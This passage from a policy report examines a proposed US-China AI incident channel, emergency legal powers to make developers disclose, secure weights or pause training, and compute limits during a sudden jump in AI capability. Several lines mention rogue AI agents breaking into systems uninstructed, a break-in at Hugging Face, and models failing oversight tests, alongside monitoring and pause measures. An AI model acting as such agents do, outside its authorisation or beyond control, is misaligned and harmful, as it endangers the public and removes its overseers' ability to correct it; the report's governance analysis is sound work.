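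Xi visited Washington later that week. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words, but with "AI" in place of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is unlikely to cause trouble, since China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. More importantly, both governments promised to "establish" a channel, and neither claimed to have one working.

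The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A military line could be a useful backup if an AI intrusion looked like the start of a war.

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text released by the Treasury. He said each country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. This was more specific than the September announcements because it made the country whose model was involved responsible for raising the alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important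 pathway' for global governance*, he had mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised to cooperate more on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what these would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským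 protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that no significant military operation should go ahead on an AI system's decision alone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements from the meeting. China's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. A duty officer in Beijing could hardly rely on a promise that only Bessent had described, in a television interview.

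As of early December, Trump expected to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). That would be their fourth meeting of 2026 and another chance to settle the details.

### What the governments have left undefined

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what qualified as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. The published accounts of the meeting do not answer these questions either. The last column of the table below lists suggested rules that both governments might accept.

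| Question | What the governments have announced | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A serious incident involving the sender's own models | A short list, such as an uninstructed break-in in the other country, the theft of weights, or an agent that nobody can stop |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing | A named office with bilingual duty officers at all hours and direct access to senior leaders |
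| How soon must a warning go out? | "Promptly", in Newsroom America's summary of Bessent's speech | Within 24 hours of the first credible evidence |
| How soon is a reply due? | Nothing | An acknowledgement within an hour and a fuller reply within 12 hours |
| What follows an alert? | Nothing | The sender supplies what the recipient needs to block the attack, and both sides preserve the evidence |

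The definition of an incident will probably be the hardest part of the channel to negotiate. The United States and China hack each other deliberately, and neither will report its own spying. A workable definition would have to cover only actions that nobody ordered, as the American agencies' definition of a control incident does. Even then, a government caught spying could blame a rogue AI agent. That excuse would be less convincing each time, particularly if the government reporting the incident had to supply logs. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments begin by agreeing on a way to define urgent safety concerns.

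Staffing should be easier. Bessent's Treasury has led the public discussion of the channel, but it isn't an obvious place for an emergency desk. The State Department has a nuclear risk reduction centre that works around the clock and has exchanged notices with Moscow since 1988. To host the channel, the centre would need a direct line to the Super Intelligence Force and to the government's model testers. China would need an equivalent office whose staff could reach the top leadership quickly, because a duty officer without permission to answer would be of little use.

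### Would anyone report a jump?

Both governments have described the channel as a line for incidents. A capability jump need not involve an incident in the ordinary sense of the word, so the most destabilising development in AI might never qualify for a warning.

| Event | Would the announced purpose cover it? |
|---|---|
| An American agent breaks into a Chinese power company | Yes, if it is serious |
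| A criminal steals the weights of a powerful model | Probably |
| A company stops a rogue agent before it leaves the building | Unclear |
| A company automates most of its research, and nothing goes wrong | Probably not |
| China hears a false rumour that this has happened | Probably not |

A broader definition might not help much. The host government may not know about the jump, because the reporting laws mostly cover harm and deception. If it did know, it would have to decide whether to reveal a strategic advantage, and an ambiguous rule would make it easy to justify saying nothing.

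Cold War practice suggests that a duty to announce breakthroughs is unrealistic. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about certain nuclear accidents, unidentified objects on their warning systems and some planned missile launches, but the agreement did not cover new weapons.

An earlier case involved an actual jump in capability. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but didn't say it was an atomic bomb. Stalin already knew about the project from spies, and soon afterwards he had Soviet scientists speed up their work. The warning gave him no useful information and no reassurance about how the United States would use the bomb. It was too vague to show whether a better warning would have slowed the arms race, but it is a good example of what to avoid.

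A right to ask questions would be more realistic than a duty to announce every jump. The 1971 agreement let either side request information about an unexplained nuclear incident. An AI version could require an answer within a day, even if the answer was only "no incident" or "we cannot discuss this". China could then ask about a rumour before acting on it. The answer might be false, but China would learn something even from a refusal. The United States could also volunteer reassurance when a leak seemed likely, without accepting a general duty to disclose its companies' progress.

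### What earlier crisis lines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the crisis, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams to Western Union by messenger, and Lawfare quotes the ambassador's later recollection that his staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat on the way.

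The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text rather than speech, which gave each side a written record and time to translate. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were there, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. An AI incident channel would have to do something similar, by explaining an alarming movement before the other side misreads it.

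The link was less useful when the two governments disagreed about facts or aims. A fast line can correct a misunderstanding, but it doesn't give either side a reason to abandon a deliberate policy. President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

Military communication between the United States and China has been much less reliable. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official with the authority to talk. In 2008, the two defence ministries agreed to set up a dedicated telephone line. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call.

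China had also called off several military meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. These included talks held under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea, and those talks did not resume until April 2024. Some Chinese strategists argue that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. On that view, refusing a call makes the United States more careful.

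An AI channel could fail for the same reason. The trade truce between the two countries is due to expire in January 2027, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions. If China ignored the channel in protest, a rogue AI agent could do a lot of damage before anyone answered.

### Building routine contact first

In *Before the first AI crisis*, a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Routine contact helps officials learn whom to call, what the other side means by a technical term, and what normal messages look like. A duty officer who has received 50 ordinary messages from Beijing is more likely to notice an unusual one.

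In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent dialogue that draws on the 1998 maritime agreement. They believe such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. However, the maritime talks were held regularly and were still interrupted from 2022 to 2024 by a dispute over Taiwan. They later resumed, which was probably easier than creating a new forum would have been. Emergency messages should have more protection than meetings, and both governments could promise in advance that duty officers would keep answering during any political dispute.

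According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that cooperation between the United States and China might start with sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive, although distrust could slow even that. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Arab News that direct contact between the governments is worth having if it is modest at first.

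The governments could practise on incidents that are already public. American officials might send a mock notice about the Medicare breach, and their Chinese counterparts could reply with the questions they would ask if the portal had been theirs. The two sides would quickly find out whether they agreed on what words such as "agent", "access" and "contained" mean.

An AI line could also adopt an easier practice from the Moscow link, whose operators have sent each other test messages every hour for decades. If the duty officers on an AI line did the same, each government would know within an hour that the other had stopped answering, and could try another route before it had anything urgent to say.

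## Emergency powers that already exist

Once a government has confirmed a jump and warned those who need to know, it may have to give the developer orders. The four most important would be to disclose what it knows, secure the model's weights against theft, pause a training run, and stop using a model internally. Stopping internal use would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for other emergencies, such as steel shortages, hostile foreign states and floods. How useful these laws would be in a sudden jump in AI capability depends on how far beyond their original purposes courts would let a government apply them, and how quickly.

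### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President direct American industry for the national defense. Congress has renewed it many times and has widened the definition of "national defense" to include many civilian emergencies. Three of its original seven parts, called titles, remain.

Title VII contains the clearest power to make a company disclose information. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden apparently relied on it in 2023, when he ordered developers to report on their training, the security of their weights and their safety tests. The institute thought the public objections to this use were legally dubious, but noted that earlier governments had mostly used section 705 for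 one-off surveys of an industry. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, but the statute remains. A single demand for test results and research logs after an alarm would be more like those surveys than Biden's continuing reporting requirement was. Officials could probably issue such a demand within a day, though the company might take weeks to comply fully.

Title I is much more coercive. Its priority power puts government orders ahead of a company's other orders. This could give government testers immediate use of a model or a cloud company's chips, but it wouldn't directly stop anything. Its allocation power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for the national defence.

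An allocation order is the closest thing in federal law to an order to pause. The Commerce Department's regulations for Title I describe directives that require a company to stop producing something or stop using particular facilities. Commerce could therefore try to direct a developer to switch its chips from a training run, or from running its internal AI researchers, to finding and repairing software flaws.

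The Institute for Law & AI considers two less direct versions, in which the government could allocate chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or order the other companies to prioritize different work. The institute thinks either would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before, and unlikely to happen. It adds that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, partly because nobody is sure how far it extends.

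Title I's conditions are also poorly suited to a sudden jump in AI capability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He could easily make these findings about advanced chips in a shortage, but it would be harder to make them about a dangerous model, because the government would want less of the model's work, not more. A bill now in the House would narrow Title I further, to declared emergencies.

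Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Title III authorises loans, purchases and subsidies. The government could use it to help pay for more secure data centres, but cannot use it to compel anyone.

Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, which protect companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under a plan approved by the President. Developers could use one to pause training together. Such agreements are slow to set up. When Trump invoked this power for munitions in June 2026, a Pentagon official said he had been working on an agreement since around September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A voluntary pause agreement would therefore help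 during a sudden jump in capability only if companies had already signed it.

As of early December 2026, the DPA remains in force only until 11 December. Congress extended it past September by attaching it to the temporary law that funds the government (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division A*). Trump used the Act again in October to support petroleum production. On 30 November, lawmakers still had no replacement for the funding law, though one senator expected an extension into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

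The Defense Production Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements. During a lapse, the President could still use the Act to help companies cooperate, but not to demand information from them or direct their production.

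### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the government came close to testing the DPA on an AI developer. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

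Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. The strength of Hegseth's case would depend on which of two things he demanded.

The more likely demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product, and that it didn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Under the regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

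Hegseth might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. The government's case for this was weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has argued that if Congress wanted to force companies to supply things they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment, if courts regard a company's training choices as expression.

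Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused the FBI's request because Congress had not granted the power. But the FBI was relying on a general procedural statute, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger legal case under the DPA.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth's deadline passed without a DPA order. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its military business. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in force. The lawsuits concerned the penalties, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government could have compelled Anthropic under Title I.

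Much of the legal reasoning still applies to a government facing a jump, even though that government would usually want more limits on a model and the Pentagon wanted fewer. An order to hand over existing test results or stop using certain chips largely avoids Baker's objection, because it does not require the company to make anything new. An order to build new security around the weights is closer to forced retraining and would be easier to challenge.

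The dispute also suggests that a legally doubtful order might hold for between a few days and a month, which could be long enough to examine a model. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Anthropic waited about four weeks from the announcement of the penalties to the California ruling.

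Officials may also hope that a threat will make an order unnecessary. That failed with Anthropic, but they have reportedly considered it again. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* summarises a Washington Post report that in November Pentagon leaders discussed using the DPA to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place. If the account is right, officials were willing to use a vague emergency power in a dispute over who should run a company.

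### Powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual basis for American sanctions. Once the President declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, he can block or restrict certain transactions with a foreign connection (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026).

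In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't allow the President to impose tariffs. The ruling leaves intact most of the powers a government would want during a sudden jump in AI capability. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) quotes the statute's list of powers, which includes the power to "investigate", "direct and compel" and "prohibit". But Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the absence of tariffs from that list, so a President who wanted to use IEEPA in a new way would have to find the power in the text.

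The requirement for a foreign connection is a much bigger problem. The emergency must come at least substantially from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve a foreign country or national. If an American company trains a model in Texas and uses it only internally, there is no obvious foreign transaction to prohibit. If the company has foreign investors or employees, the government might argue that the transaction requirement is met, but that wouldn't show that the danger came from abroad.

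The government would have a far better case against a foreign developer. The President could prohibit American cloud companies from serving that developer, which would interrupt any training run on chips it rented from them. If foreign hackers were trying to steal an American model, IEEPA would allow sanctions on the hackers, but it wouldn't clearly let the President tell the model's developer how to protect its weights.

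IEEPA does not cover personal communications or "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on these exceptions to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights count as informational material.

Export controls have fewer such problems and don't require an emergency. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. "Export" can also include posting private data on the internet or showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. If Commerce put a model's weights under export controls, the developer would need licences for many of its foreign researchers to work with them. This would help protect the weights and might also slow internal use, though American staff could keep working with them.

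The Commerce Department has tried to restrict exports of AI model weights once, through a rule issued in January 2025 under Biden. The rule covered the most advanced unpublished models, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

The US Commerce Department can act very quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular activity needs a licence, without the usual public consultation. On 26 August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of certain chips to China and Russia with immediate effect. The letters are for specific dangers, such as weapons programmes and foreign military use, so officials would have to connect a new AI model with one of them. That would be easier for a large gain in hacking or biological ability than for a gain in research speed.

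The November 2026 rule restricting remote access to some advanced chips also lets Commerce limit what foreign customers do with hardware that never leaves a data centre. That could hinder a foreign developer's training run, but it wouldn't affect an American developer using its own chips in the United States.

The institute considers the First Amendment the main legal risk to export controls on AI models. In the 1990s, courts struck down controls on publishing encryption software because they restricted speech in advance. The institute thinks model weights may have less protection than source code because people can't read the weights. A company that wanted to keep its model secret would have an even weaker free-speech argument, because the government would not be preventing it from publishing anything.

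### Declared emergencies and the Communications Act

The National Emergencies Act sets out how a President declares a national emergency, but the emergency powers come from other statutes. A President can declare an emergency within hours, but must name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but would normally need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto.

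The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency", so a President could probably declare one over a jump in AI capability, but would still need a statute that grants the powers he wanted to use. When the Institute for Law & AI wrote its analysis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act had been the only or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act.

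Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 would allow the most drastic step. In a war or national emergency, the President can close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. Computers emit such radiation, so the government might argue that the section covers a data centre. But Congress added this language in 1951 to stop enemy bombers from navigating by American signals. The institute considers its use on AI unlikely and unprecedented. A separate clause fits the internet better. It lets the President close wire communication facilities, but only in a war or under threat of one.

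### Could the President simply order it?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Under the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which has become the standard one, a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

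The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. A President who seized a data centre today without a new statute would therefore probably lose in court, and would also owe the owner compensation. An order to pause training is less drastic than a seizure, but it would still need a legal basis.

Roberts wrote in the tariff decision that courts should be sceptical when a President relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress, according to SCOTUSblog. That part of his opinion lacked a majority because the court's three Democratic appointees did not join it, but lower courts may still find it persuasive.

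An unlawful order can work for a while. The government kept control of the steel mills for nearly eight weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled. After a jump in AI capability, eight weeks might cover most of the emergency. But an unlawful order would make other developers less willing to report their own jumps, even though some officials may be tempted to issue one.

Asking the company to pause would often be faster than using emergency powers. OpenAI paused parts of its training more than once in 2026 without an order from a court or agency. A developer frightened by its own model might welcome a White House request, particularly if its competitors received the same one, but a developer that believed it was about to win the race would be much less likely to agree.

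### Slower federal powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to provide confidential information for an industry study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. This power would be a useful alternative to section 705 of the DPA, especially if the DPA had lapsed. The FTC can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices. In several data-security cases it reached settlements that required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. Such cases take far too long for an emergency, and the commission would have to show a likely injury to consumers, which is difficult with a model that no consumer has used.

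The government can also put conditions in its contracts, and future ones might require a developer to report dangerous capabilities and let officials inspect its security. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts would probably uphold safety conditions in federal AI contracts. But a company can decline the contract, and Anthropic showed in February that a developer may give up a lot of government business rather than accept terms it dislikes.

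### State governors

Governors often have broader emergency powers over domestic private companies than the President does. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the governor can proclaim an emergency when there is "extreme peril" to people and property. The statute's examples include fires, epidemics and cyberterrorism. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay.

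Texas, which has many large data centres, has a similar law. Its definition of a disaster includes an imminent threat and a "cybersecurity event". The governor would have a strong case for closing a data centre that was hosting a rogue agent during an attack on Texas hospitals. The case would be much weaker if a company had only found that its model was far better at research, because the governor would have to explain what harm was imminent.

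A governor could issue an order within hours that in principle covered all four actions. Enforcing it would be harder. A California order would bind managers in San Francisco, but the chips might be in Texas and the weights in several states. The company could argue that California was regulating business in other states, and a valid federal order would override a conflicting state one. State courts can also limit governors. In October 2020, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down the law behind many of the governor's Covid orders, about seven months after the first order.

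Neither state has a team of model testers comparable to the federal government's, so a governor would probably have to rely on the company's account, federal testers or outside experts for technical advice.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the most explicit powers over advanced models, and the Commission has been able to use them since August 2026. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and to request access to the model, including its source code.

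Article 93 allows stronger measures. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties under the Act, or that it reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

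The Commission would probably need weeks to act. Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. It may also hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer first. A serious evaluation of an unfamiliar model could take longer than either the response period or the dialogue.

These powers may not cover an unreleased model, because the Act has a research exemption. The words "withdraw" and "recall" also make little sense for a model that was never on the market. However, the Act's introductory text suggests that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. The Commission could argue that an internal model that writes most of a company's commercial software is essential to the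 company's products. The company would reply that the model is a research tool.

The Commission has a better argument when a company is training a model it intends to sell. Its guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with the main training run, and developers must assess and reduce serious risks throughout that cycle. But Article 93 doesn't mention pausing a training run, so the Commission would have to describe the pause as a way of reducing risk, which a developer could plausibly contest.

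Most frontier models are also in American data centres, which the Commission has no power to close. Its leverage comes from controlling access to the European market. A company might accept a short pause to keep selling its other models in Europe, but a developer about to gain an enormous advantage might pay the fine.

### Britain

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broad enough to cover all four actions. Ministers can use it when an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. A threat to national security must come from war or terrorism, but a threat to human welfare can come from any event that may cause deaths or disrupt supplies of money, food, water or energy, among other things. A model that could disable the electricity grid might therefore qualify before anyone had used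 it for an attack.

Emergency regulations can prohibit specified activities and requisition, confiscate or destroy property. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the King would cause serious delay, so they could be ready within hours. Ministers must be satisfied that the measures are urgent, that existing law may be too slow or ineffective, and that each measure is proportionate.

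The limits on these powers are fairly strict. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down, and the maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months. Governments have been very reluctant to use Part 2, and did not use it even for covid, when Parliament passed a new act instead.

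These powers matter because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Ministers could order its managers there to stop using a model even if the chips were abroad, but they could not send British police to an American data centre to check that the managers had complied.

Britain has also moved towards more specific powers over data centres. It designated them as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which brought them more government support but did not allow ministers to give them orders. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would put larger data centres under cybersecurity regulation. It would also let ministers direct regulated organisations when a threat to their computer systems endangers national security. This power would suit the theft of a model's weights or an AI agent operating out of control in a data centre, but it would be poorly suited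 to a case where the model was secure and the concern was how capable it had become.

### The powers compared

Under current law, the US government could fairly confidently demand information from an American developer. It would have to rely on an untested allocation order or the company's consent to pause a training run or stop internal use.

In the table, "arguable" means a government lawyer could make a reasonable case but the courts have not settled the question. The times are estimates of how soon an order could take effect, before any court challenge.

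| Power | Disclose | Secure weights | Pause training | Stop internal use | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | Yes | No | No | No | Days to weeks |
| DPA, Title I | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Hours to days |
| DPA, voluntary agreement | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree | Months, unless signed in advance |
| IEEPA | Only with a foreign link | Only against foreign transfers | Mainly for foreign developers that use American services | Doubtful for an American developer | Hours to days |
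| Export controls | Partly, through licence applications | Yes, against foreign access | Only for foreign users of American chips | Only for foreign staff | Same day by letter |
| Communications Act, section 706 | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Hours to days |
| Presidential order without a statute | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Hours |
| FTC | Yes | Through a settlement | Unlikely | Unlikely | Weeks for information, often years for a case |
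| State governors | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Hours |
| EU AI Act | Yes for released models, uncertain for others | Yes for released models, uncertain for others | Uncertain | Uncertain | Weeks |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, if the threat is serious enough | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Hours |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Yes, about cyber threats | Yes | Only to deal with a cyber threat | Only to deal with a cyber threat | Probably days |

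## Temporary limits on computing power

A government that wanted a developer to pause would have to decide which uses of compute should stop, whatever its legal authority. Large models need so many chips that officials could slow a jump by limiting compute before they understood how the model worked. A pause would not remove the new ability, but it would give testers time to examine the model and network defenders time to repair their software.

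### What a government could restrict

The broadest order would switch off every chip at a site. Narrower orders would do less damage if the alarm were false, as most first alarms would be.

| Restriction | Who receives the order | How officials could check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs | The developer and the operators of its data centres | Training plans and job records, compared with power use | Existing models, however heavily the company uses them |
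| Reinforcement learning | The developer | Records of each run and of new versions of the weights | Gains from giving an existing model better tools or more time |
| AI agents doing research inside the company | The developer | Agent logs and the chip-hours spent on research, compared with earlier months | Human research, and any agent work that the order doesn't define as research |
| Public service | The developer and the cloud companies that resell its model | Anyone can try to use the model | Internal use, and weights that people have already downloaded |
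| Sales of cloud capacity | Cloud companies | Contracts, billing records and identity checks on customers | Developers with their own chips, and foreign cloud companies |

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Developers use it to turn a model that predicts text into an agent that can program or do research, so a ban on RL alone could prevent many of the important gains in a jump. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. If a government copied them as its emergency rule, the rule would not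 restrict a company whose agents were already doing the research.

A limit on research agents would do the most to slow an intelligence explosion, but it would also be the hardest to check, since a chip running a research agent looks much like a chip serving a customer. OpenAI has imposed a small version of this limit on itself. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused that access because the model had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

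Officials could use any laptop to check whether a company had obeyed an order to close its public AI service, but the order might backfire. The company could reassign the chips that had served customers to its research agents. If officials are worried about an intelligence explosion, the order should also limit internal use.

### Why a training threshold gives little time

The simplest rule would ban any training run above a set number of FLOP. The EU requires notification starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A large cluster can exceed both thresholds quickly.

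Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that peak. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster performs 100,000 × 0.4 × 989 trillion × 86,400 operations a day, or about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

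| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15 days | nearly 5 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

If officials learned of the middle run only when it passed 10²⁵ FLOP and then took two weeks to agree on an order, the developer would already have used nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule based on the compute a company plans to use would work better, because the company knows that figure before the run starts and officials could issue an order before any work is wasted.

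Even a well-timed threshold would miss a jump that came from running an existing model more intensively. Suppose the same developer finished its model last month. The model uses 200 billion of its weights for each token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so each token takes about 400 billion operations. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, so assume they reach 10% of their peak speed. The cluster could then produce about 25 million tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 500,000 agents, about 17 times as many as Anthropic was running in August 2026.

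In a month those agents would use about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none of which would count as training. The company could go from 50,000 research agents to 500,000 in a day without getting closer to the threshold. The threshold would also become less effective as the agents found ways to train models more efficiently. If they doubled training efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model that used to need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

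A limit on the chip-hours a company uses for AI research would address this more directly. Officials might set the limit at the company's average for the month before the alarm, which would do the company little harm if the alarm was false. The company could then not add chips to the loop, but better software would still let it run more agents, or more capable ones, on the same chips. The limit would therefore have to fall over time if the loop was fast.

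Some research should continue during a pause, including work on understanding the new model and finding flaws in its safeguards. An exemption for safety work would be sensible, but it would need to define what counts, because a method that makes a model more obedient often makes it more useful as well. The limit would also need to leave enough compute for monitoring, since the agents still running would be more dangerous without it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system used about 20% as much compute as the activity it watched.

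### The voluntary pauses of 2026

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026 are the best available evidence on how a government's version might work.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in at Hugging Face | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks. Its largest planned RL run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment requirements |
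| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | Work on models outside that group | Agents tested the defences, and staff repaired the flaws they found |
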